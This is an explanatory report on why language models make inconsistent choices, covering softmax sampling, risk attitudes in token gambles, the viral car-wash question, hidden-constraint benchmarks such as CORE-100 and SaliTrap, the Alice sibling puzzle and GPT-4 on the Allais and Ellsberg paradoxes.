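# Inconsistent decisions by language models, and what they show about the models' preferences

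## How a chat model makes a choice, and what would count as a preference

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. A chat model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat models now take part in real decisions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, lending and household saving among their uses.

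Language models often make inconsistent decisions. A model may get an easy practical question wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and then solve a betting problem that looks harder. It may also change its answer when someone repeats the question or reorders the options. Economists and computer scientists study these choices to find out whether they reflect anything stable, and whether it should be called a "preference".

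### From probabilities to an answer

A chat model writes one small piece of text at a time. Engineers call the pieces tokens. Most are words or parts of words, and "word" will do for them here, because the bets described below pay out in a play currency that also goes by the name of tokens. For every word in its vocabulary the model computes a score, known as a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

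P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of word i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses each next word. The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the prompt asks for a reply of A or B. The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds, and its logarithm, the log-odds, depends only on the gap between the two scores and on the temperature:

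ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (u_A − u_B)/τ

If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the temperature is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the model picks A 73% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model should in theory pick A every time, though small numerical differences in the computation can still change an answer. Temperature never changes which option has the higher score, but a very low temperature makes a slight lean and a strong one look alike.

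A run is one answer from a model to one prompt, with no earlier conversation. The choice rate is the share of runs of the same prompt in which the model picks a given option. A single run is weak evidence of the choice rate. If one model picks A in 55% of runs and another in 95%, both will pick A in a single run about half the time. If the true choice rate for A is 60%, ten runs will include four to eight As about 90% of the time, and a hundred runs will usually include 52 to 68.

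When a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, researchers can read the scores directly instead of running the same prompt many times. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models. For five commercial models, they estimated choice probabilities, mostly from repeated answers. Their prompts offered two investment portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%, and asked for a single letter. The scores also showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on words other than A or B, which a count of As and Bs would miss.

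The shortcut works only when the model answers immediately. Many models write out some reasoning first, and each word of that reasoning is also sampled at random. The choice rate is then an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times. They selected eight prompts that produced mixed answers, and the average rate of "yes" across them was 46.3%. Because they selected for variability, this rate may not hold for résumé prompts in general, but the mixed answers show that the model can make either decision about the same candidate with the same résumé. Sentences in the reasoning that described the candidate as overqualified pushed the answer towards "no".

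A model's reasoning influences its answer but doesn't always determine it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B play a heroin-dependent patient and offered it $14 now or $280 in 19 days. The model wrote that it would prefer the $14 today, gave a reason, and then answered "later".

### One bet and its vocabulary

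In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) told models they were playing a choice game. One option was a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The other was a sure amount, which the researchers varied from 5 to 15 tokens.

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 tokens and nothing, it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so they would take the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but would choose a sure 11 over the gamble. Someone who takes the sure 9 is risk-averse. They give up one token on average in exchange for certainty, which is not irrational.

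The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. A chooser who prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 11 to the gamble, has a certainty equivalent between the two. A risk-neutral chooser's is 10. To estimate it for a model, Mikaelson and colleagues ran each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure amount, and found where the curve crossed 50%. Averaged over several question formats, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, which is clearly risk averse, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk neutral. The second figure is below 10 because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token. A model that takes the gamble at 9 and the sure amount at 10, where the two have the same expected value, crosses 50% at about 9.5.

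A low certainty equivalent could also arise because the chooser has little use for more than a few tokens. Such a chooser would take the sure amount whatever its attitude to risk. The authors acknowledge that they did not separate the two explanations.

One option dominates another if it pays at least as much in every outcome and more in at least one. This test doesn't depend on the chooser's attitude to risk. A sure 20 would dominate the gamble, but a sure 11 does not, because the gamble might pay 20. Buchanan and Foster used a looser version for portfolios, in which the better one has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. All twelve of their models gave the better portfolio the higher probability in every such pair. Buchanan and Foster concede that a chooser who enjoys risk could reasonably prefer the other portfolio.

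### Wrong answers and inconsistent answers

A question of fact has a correct answer, and so does a choice in which one option dominates the other, as long as the chooser wants more tokens. But there is no correct answer when the choice is between a sure 9 tokens and the gamble. As Buchanan and Foster put it, when ends conflict, the tradeoff is a matter of preference that analysis cannot settle.

A set of answers can be inconsistent even when no single answer is an error, meaning that it differs from a correct one. Someone could reasonably take a sure 9 tokens over the gamble, and someone who likes risk could reasonably take the gamble over a sure 11. But no one who wants more tokens could reasonably do both, because that would imply preferring 9 tokens to 11.

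A model can also be consistently wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. For each task, it takes the success rate p over repeated runs and computes (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. By this measure, a model that recommended walking to the car wash in every run would be fully consistent.

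### What counts as a preference

Below, "preference" means a disposition to choose that stays the same when irrelevant details of the choice change. The idea that a preference is a disposition has a long history in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

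Some philosophers think desire also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. The definition used here leaves out that requirement. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) does too. It studies models' stable dispositions to choose some tasks over others and sets aside whether models feel anything.

The second half of the definition matters more. Buchanan and Foster prove that a softmax draw is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a chooser gives each option a fixed value, adds a random shock and takes the highest total. The score corresponds to the fixed value, and the temperature sets the size of the shock. This identity holds for every word that a softmax produces, including "the" after "on", so we cannot infer from it alone that a model has a preference or that log-odds measure the strength of one. Rios-Sialer and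 colleagues write that a model whose choice flips when the options swap places "is not expressing a preference".

The size of the stakes is relevant to a bet, unlike the order of the options, their labels, or wording that leaves the content unchanged. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral on a gamble worth $10 on average, but valued one worth $10 million at about 8% below its expected value. People also tend to grow more cautious as sums rise. The shift is compatible with a genuine preference, though it means that choices on small bets poorly predict choices on large ones.

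A model can have a preference without giving the same answer every time. If it takes a gamble in 70% of runs, whichever way the question is worded, it has a disposition towards that gamble.

### Three tests that can disagree

Repeatability means that a model gives the same answer each time it runs the same prompt. Robustness to rewording means that its answers agree across prompts that pose the same choice in different words, order or format. If the model's answers vary between runs, testing this means comparing how often it chooses each option under each version. Coherence means that its answers to different but related questions fit a single set of preferences and beliefs.

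Three imagined models, facing the gamble on 20 tokens or nothing, show how the tests come apart.

| Imagined model | Gamble against a sure 9 | Gamble against a sure 11 | Repeatability | Robustness to rewording | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-follower | Takes whichever comes first | Takes whichever comes first | Passes | Fails | Passes while the order stays fixed |
| Waverer | Gambles in 60% of runs, in any wording | Gambles in 40% of runs, in any wording | Fails | Passes | Passes |
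| Reverser | Always takes the sure 9, in any wording | Always gambles, in any wording | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If the gamble is always listed first, the list-follower takes it both times, as would a chooser who valued it above 11 tokens. The waverer makes the same choice in two runs of the same prompt only 52% of the time, but its choice rates fit a certainty equivalent of about 10 tokens. The reverser would swap a sure 11 tokens for the gamble and then the gamble for a sure 9, losing two tokens for certain.

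Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always chose according to the order of the options in one experiment. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set deadlines of one, two or five years. When they swapped the order of the options, it kept its answer in only 6% of pairs at one year, none at two years and 6% at five, while random choice would have kept it in about half. The overall results hid this effect, because the model picked the larger sum 47–53% of the time, about as often as it would have by chance.

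A model can also rank options coherently and still be strongly affected by the order in which they appear. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, eleven of the twelve models ranked portfolios without a cycle in more than 95% of the scored triples. Given two identical portfolios, most of the same models put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster had averaged out the effect of position before checking for cycles, so the coherence scores describe the corrected rankings. They also note that favouring one of two identical portfolios leaves the chooser no worse off.

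### Other names for the same tests

Researchers have not agreed on names for these properties. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that they had no common definition of "consistency" and that some definitions contradicted each other. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" to mean repeatability, and "robustness" to mean tolerance of faulty tools and altered data formats as well as rewording.

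Mikaelson and colleagues use "stability" for both repeatability and robustness to rewording, and "consistency" for similar behaviour across larger changes, such as a change in who receives the payoff. Their stability scores measure spread, so a higher score means a less stable model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.312 on repeated runs, while the other three models scored 0.034 or less. It was therefore the least repeatable of the four, although the researchers describe it as more stable in one sentence of the paper.

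*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses "semantic stability" to mean robustness to rewording, measured with the random draws switched off. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a "consistency rate" that can pool answers across different prompts and different random draws. When it does, a low rate doesn't show whether repeatability or robustness failed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "coherence" to mean the share of answers that pick the only option able to pay out before the deadline, which is closer to correctness. The rest of this report describes findings in terms of repeatability, robustness to rewording and coherence, whatever the original papers call them.

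## Everyday questions that models get wrong

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

According to the Italian news report *Chatbot in crisi* (Punto Informatico), ChatGPT and Copilot recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, while Google's Gemini did best. Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question repeatedly (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*), and only five answered correctly every time.

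Models still disagreed on the question in *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll that the software company Opper had published by June 2026. Of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. Each model answered only once, so the poll is weak evidence of what any of them usually recommends. GPT-5.5 recommended walking in one Opper poll and driving in another.

### How a short distance can outweigh a missing car

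The leading explanation is that models give too much weight to a prominent detail and too little to an unstated requirement. The question includes a short distance, which people would usually walk, but leaves unstated that the car must be at the car wash. Li and colleagues call such a requirement a hidden constraint.

A hidden constraint could settle the answer, so that distance no longer counts once the car has to be there, or it could be one consideration among several, which a very short distance can outweigh. Li and colleagues tested these possibilities on seven models with published weights: five Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They made each model answer immediately and measured the probabilities it gave to the words WALK and DRIVE. Their score, s, is the log-odds of WALK over DRIVE, so a positive score means the model favours walking.

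Li and colleagues began with three errands, each in six wordings: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car-wash question. Their average scores on it ranged from 2.2, or odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, to 13.8, or about a million to 1. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in every wording, by about 11 to 1 on average. Across all three errands, the other six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts. The tyre errand is a poor test, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and Li and colleagues list it elsewhere as an example of breaking a hidden constraint.

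Next, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at any distance. If the constraint settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change. If it were one consideration among several, the score would fall with distance much as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

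s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the shift that the constraint causes, a negative number.

All seven models fitted the second pattern, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. Four of the models show how the same pattern can produce right and wrong answers.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
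|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint had its largest effect on Qwen3-4B, which still favoured walking because it had leaned so heavily that way to begin with. GPT-OSS-120B shifted about as much as Qwen3.5-27B, but it got the car wash question right because it barely favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. Someone who asked only the original question might have concluded that it reasoned about the car. GPT-OSS-20B still favoured walking to a car wash two kilometres away.

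The correlations are weak evidence, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. They also don't show that the shift is constant. For Qwen3-4B, the shift was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1. The more informative result is that distance affected the car-wash answer at all.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the prompt. In the six models that failed, changing or blanking out the distance moved the answer towards driving, while changing the errand had smaller effects, some towards driving and some away from it. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement text, so they treat these results only as supporting evidence.

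A model can still choose correctly when a constraint only shifts the score. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheap business that couldn't provide the service the customer needed. The price affected the scores, but at every price, five of six models chose the business that could do the job. On this account, a model fails when the misleading detail is strong and the shift is too small to overcome it.

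These measurements describe the answers models give before writing any reasoning. That matters because the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, according to IBM scientist Chris Hay in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

### The requirements models miss most often

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and ran each one ten times on 14 models. Of these prompts, 142 had a hidden constraint and 141 were rewrites without it. The rest varied the strength of the misleading detail or how openly the prompt stated the constraint, or served as controls. The researchers sorted the constraints into five families.

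| Family | Example of the hidden constraint | Average accuracy when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy on it ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 60.6%. The overall average was 84.2%, so the models handled most hidden constraints well, and the car wash is an unusually hard case.

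Accuracy also rose as the misleading detail weakened. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions. In one scenario, for example, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest detail, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. This fits the explanation, although a model that based its answer only on distance would also correctly recommend driving when the car wash was two miles away.

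When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, average accuracy fell to 73.9%. Some models seemed to choose the cautious option whether or not they had a reason to. The 500 prompts couldn't establish this because the rewrites changed too much besides the constraint. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later set for a fair comparison.

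### When a right answer comes from a habit of caution

A model that answers "drive" to every question about walking or driving will get the car wash question right, but only by luck. This can be tested by asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, and so doesn't need to bring the car. A model that takes this difference into account will now recommend walking, while the model that always answers "drive" will get the question wrong.

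Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, around this idea. It has 100 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differ by a small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp, which is not. In July 2026, ten models chose between two labelled options seven times for each scenario.

Selectivity measures how much the constraint changes a model's choices. If p_A is the choice rate for the constraint-respecting option when the constraint applies, and p_R is the choice rate for the same option when it doesn't, then selectivity is:

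S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chose correctly would score 1 − 0 = 1. The habitual driver would score 1 − 1 = 0, and so would a model that always picked the first option, because the options appeared in the same order in both versions of a scenario.

Selectivity (S) is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models differ by 0.21 in selectivity, but by only 0.08 when the constraint applies.

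| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Looking only at questions where the constraint applies therefore makes a model seem better than it is. Its accuracy over both versions is the average of p_A and 1 − p_R. Subtracting that from p_A gives the overstatement:

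p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

All ten models applied a missing constraint more often than they overlooked a real one, which makes the overstatement positive for each of them. GPT-5.4's accuracy drops from 92% to about 80% when both versions count.

Going by its most frequent answer, GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 100 scenarios right when the constraint applied. In 29 of those 92, it chose the same option when the constraint was removed, so there is no evidence that the constraint affected nearly a third of its right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 100 right but kept the same option in 19 when the constraint was removed.

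But the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. Driving there to buy a gift card goes against what the human raters preferred, but the driver still gets the card. A high p_R could therefore reflect either a mild preference for the safer option or poor reasoning, and selectivity doesn't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues make claims only about models' behaviour, not about how a model arrives at its answer.

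Models again overlooked presence constraints most often. On average they chose correctly in 73% of runs when a presence constraint applied, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other families. They applied constraints that weren't there at similar rates in all families, from 19% to 28%. Results on presence constraints varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right, while GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. DeepSeek R1, which is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, was right in 85%, so reasoning helps less than Hay's explanation might suggest.

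Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in the IBM article that the car-wash question no longer works because models have learned it. If they have, what they learned didn't carry over to similar questions. The models in CORE-100 recommended driving only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. All ten models were available by July 2026, so these figures don't show how newer ones would do.

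### Instructions that seemed to help

A natural remedy is to tell the model to think harder. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that some instructions raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the original question. But an instruction that makes a model more cautious about everything will also raise that score. On paired scenarios, it would raise both p_A and p_R and leave selectivity unchanged.

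Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four of the CORE-100 models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for reaching the goal, and break the goal into steps or resources. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction showed a statistically significant improvement in selectivity. DeepSeek R1 improved by 0.04 when instructed to break down the goal. The estimated effect was negative for six of the twelve combinations.

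GPT-5.4 had the most room to improve on presence constraints, but it barely improved. Each instruction raised its p_A by 0.004. It was already choosing correctly in the other four families, so the gain must have come from the 16 presence scenarios, where it equals two or three percentage points over a base of 47%. Listing the conditions also made GPT-5.4 apply constraints more often when they were absent, which lowered its selectivity by 0.04.

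A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 began to apply constraints that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on prompts where the constraint did apply hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

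Listing the conditions had seemed to help on the earlier benchmark, where it raised the share of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. General caution can't explain this gain, because GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the constraint. The two benchmarks differ in their scenarios, answer formats and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference matters.

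Llama 4 Scout's overall score was misleading. With the instruction, its score on all 500 prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on the prompts with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, so another wording might work better. Anyone who tests new wordings will also need to choose the grader's instructions carefully. When GPT-5.4 graded with instructions that described the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where the constraint no longer applied. With neutral instructions, it graded all of them correctly.

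### Knowledge that models have but don't use

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may lack the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have the fact and fail to apply it. Li and colleagues found that stating the requirement in the prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on constrained scenarios from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of similar length had no effect. That result fits either explanation, because the added clause could supply a missing fact or lead the model to apply one it already had.

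Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the explanations apart in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil but include plenty of numbers to calculate with. A request might involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, igniting a lighter 50 metres underwater, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The right response is to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan.

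The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of requests, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Models were more likely to fail when a request contained more numbers. This is consistent with the idea that prominent details distract models from hidden ones, although requests with more numbers may also differ in other ways.

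Some answers mentioned the problem and then complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5%. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but their calculation leaves out the requests in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those requests lowers the rate to about 56%, which is still high.

Wu and colleagues took the answers of this kind from four models and asked the models about the same situations again. In one version they revealed the trap, and in another they asked about the underlying fact without the original task. All four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time in both versions. Revealing the trap gives the answer away, so the version without the task is better evidence. It shows that a model can know a plan is impossible and still supply it.

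The result doesn't settle the car wash case. Wu and colleagues retested only answers in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it's unsurprising that the model knew about it. A model that recommends walking usually doesn't mention the car's location. Wu and colleagues didn't retest such failures.

Other evidence suggests that models have the relevant knowledge there too. In the distance experiment, the car-wash errand moved all seven models towards driving, though not always far enough. GPT-5.5, which recommended walking in one of Opper's polls, explained in another that the car has to be at the car wash.

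SaliTrap's failure rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each request and kept the ones it got wrong. If it spotted a trap too easily, they rewrote the request to hide the trap better. They then favored requests that produced the worst failures. They say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how common they are.

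They also found that short instructions, such as telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible, made models avoid more traps. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap. Without a matching set of feasible requests, we can't tell whether the instructions improved the models' judgement or just made them more likely to treat any request as infeasible.

### A family puzzle with different numbers

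Models can also fail at easy questions that contain no misleading detail. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is also his sister.

They used four pairs of small numbers, which change the answer but not the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. GPT-4o, then the best model, was right 65% of the time on average across the four versions and several ways of asking. Most models scored below 20%.

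Sampling can't explain the pattern. On the versions where a model did badly, its most common answer was wrong, so taking the majority answer over many runs would not have helped.

The models had the necessary skills. Nezhurina and colleagues asked simpler questions about similar families, including how many girls there are in total. That answer is also M + 1, and most models got it right nearly every time, whatever the numbers. They could identify Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters, yet they often left her out when counting her brother's sisters. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised their average accuracy, even though the word "she" had already made this clear.

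GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) extended the work to models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. These did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied considerably between versions of equal difficulty. R1 and o1-mini had both come out by early 2025, so the finding may not hold for current models.

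Judging a model by a single version of the puzzle can mislead. A person who can solve it for four sisters can solve it for one, and we tend to assume the same of a model. GPT-4 would have seemed reliable to someone who tried only the version with one sister, and incapable to someone who tried only the version with four.

At about the same time, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported a broader mismatch between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models. It compared the errors of several model families with how difficult people found the questions. Models tended to do better on questions that people found easier, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the easiest. People's judgments of difficulty were therefore a poor guide to whether a model would get a particular easy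 question right.

### Are these trick questions?

Some people blamed the car-wash question itself. IBM quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example", and Danilevsky argues that a model can hardly know what a person wants if the question is intentionally murky. On this view, the person might have had another reason to visit the car wash, so the model's answer fit a reasonable reading of the question.

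The models' explanations don't support this very well. When GPT-5.5 recommended walking in Opper's poll, its explanation was that walking suited the goal of getting the car washed. It had identified the purpose of the trip but recommended an option that would leave the car unwashed.

The human ratings in CORE-100 are a more general test of whether the scenarios were unclear. If they were, people should also have disagreed about them or missed the constraints. Five people rated each version of each scenario, and they could answer that both options were fine, that neither was, or that it depended. The versions differed by only a word or two, and nothing in the text pointed out the difference. People still chose the constraint-respecting option in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied and in 9.8% when it didn't.

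However, Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. At least four of the five raters had to agree on each version, which guaranteed high agreement. They acknowledge that this makes the human figures optimistic. The 22 raters were also trained in the task and may have read more carefully than most people. The ratings show that people can readily understand these 100 scenarios, but a new group might score lower than 0.87 for selectivity.

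The objection is sometimes right. Li and colleagues began with 141 candidate scenarios and dropped several because the constraint was open to dispute, so a model that "failed" them might have had a good reason for its answer. One scenario assumed that household bleach can't go in a swimming pool, but it can. Another depended on a post office's appointment rules for passports, which the raters didn't know about.

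The car-wash question itself may have failed the human checks, because the list of rejected scenarios includes one with the same identifier as that question in the 500-prompt benchmark. A scenario could fail for several reasons, including unnatural wording, so this doesn't mean that the raters would have chosen to walk. But their ratings may cover only similar questions, and not the one that started the argument.

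The objection that these are trick questions is strongest against SaliTrap, whose requests were rewritten to make the traps harder to see. The Alice puzzle states every number the model needs, so the objection is weakest there. It also wouldn't explain why GPT-4 could solve the puzzle with one set of numbers and not with another.

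## Bets that models solve, and why stated odds can make a choice easier

Current chat models handle simple bets well, even though bets look harder than errands. A bet involves probabilities and some arithmetic, while the car wash question only requires noticing that the car has to come along. Older language models didn't handle simple bets well, and their failures help show what a model needs to choose sensibly between gambles.

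### Coin tosses that early models got wrong

Tang and Kejriwal (2022), in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, tested four non-chat language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird), which answered multiple-choice questions by scoring each possible answer. Kejriwal describes one question in The Conversation: if a coin comes up heads you win a diamond, and if it comes up tails you lose a car. Which would you take? The question requires no arithmetic, because heads brings a gain and tails a loss. The models chose tails about half the time.

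Tang and Kejriwal also examined whether the models could learn to prefer a valuable item, such as a diamond, to a cheap one, such as a plastic pen. Betting on the pen is a mistake only for someone who values the diamond more, so judging a model's bet irrational requires some idea of what the model values.

The models did much better after training on example bets. Anderson (2023), in *Putting the Rational Thinking Skills of Language Models to the Test*, quotes Kejriwal's estimate that they scored over 80% even when the prizes were new to them. A middling option counted as a success, so the standard was lenient. The researchers then replaced the coin with a card or a die and kept the odds the same. Performance fell by more than 25% on average according to the paper, or by 15 to 20% by Kejriwal's account to Anderson, but stayed well above chance.

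A model that had learned to compare gains and losses would also have solved the bet when a card replaced the coin. These models had learned something closer to the form of the coin question. So even when every number in a bet is stated, a model still needs a general method for using them.

### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

GPT-4 had such a method, at least for some bets. In *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024) tested the model on two puzzles in which people's choices contradict expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory gives each outcome a utility, a measure of how much the chooser values it, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A risk-averse chooser can follow the theory, because a second $1,000 may be worth less to them than the first.

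The first puzzle is the Allais paradox, which dates from 1953. One version offers a choice between two gambles:

| | 66% chance | 33% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | z | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble B | z | $2,400 | $2,400 |

Both gambles pay the same amount, z, in the first column, so z shouldn't affect the choice. If u is the utility of a payoff and u(0) is zero, then z cancels out:

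EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.33 × u($2,500) − 0.34 × u($2,400)

But z does affect what people choose. In a classic experiment, 83% of participants chose A when z was zero, but only 18% did when z was $2,400, which makes B a sure $2,400. GPT-4 chose A both times. In its replies, it calculated the expected values, and A's was $9 higher in each case ($825 against $816, then $2,409 against $2,400).

In the other version, the first choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, giving a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both by the same number can't change which gamble has the higher expected utility. Only 20% of people took the $4,000 gamble in the first choice, but 65% took it in the second. GPT-4 again calculated expected values and took the $4,000 gamble both times.

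Anyone who maximises expected value will pass both tests, because expected value is the same as expected utility for someone who values every dollar equally. Passing therefore shows that GPT-4 did the calculation and followed the result, but reveals little else about its attitude to risk. In one reply, GPT-4 noted that a risk-averse chooser might take the sure $3,000, then described itself as more risk-tolerant.

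In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In the first choice, you choose between a bet that pays $100 if you draw a red ball and one that pays $100 if you draw a yellow ball. In the second, you choose between betting on "red or black" and betting on "yellow or black". The second choice only adds black to both options, so someone who prefers red to yellow in the first should prefer "red or black" in the second.

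About 60% of people bet on red in the first choice, and about 72% bet on "yellow or black" in the second. The odds of both bets are known: one third for red and two thirds for "yellow or black". GPT-4 chose the same two bets. It justified the second by claiming that "yellow or black" was more likely to win because it always had 60 winning balls. This is wrong because "red or black" could have anywhere from 30 to 90.

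Nobandegani and colleagues call this pair of choices a clear violation of expected utility theory, but it is one only if GPT-4 preferred one option to the other. Someone who expects 30 yellow balls and 30 black ones would see both choices as ties and could pick either option each time. GPT-4's claim about a higher chance of winning, though, suggests that it didn't see the second choice as a tie.

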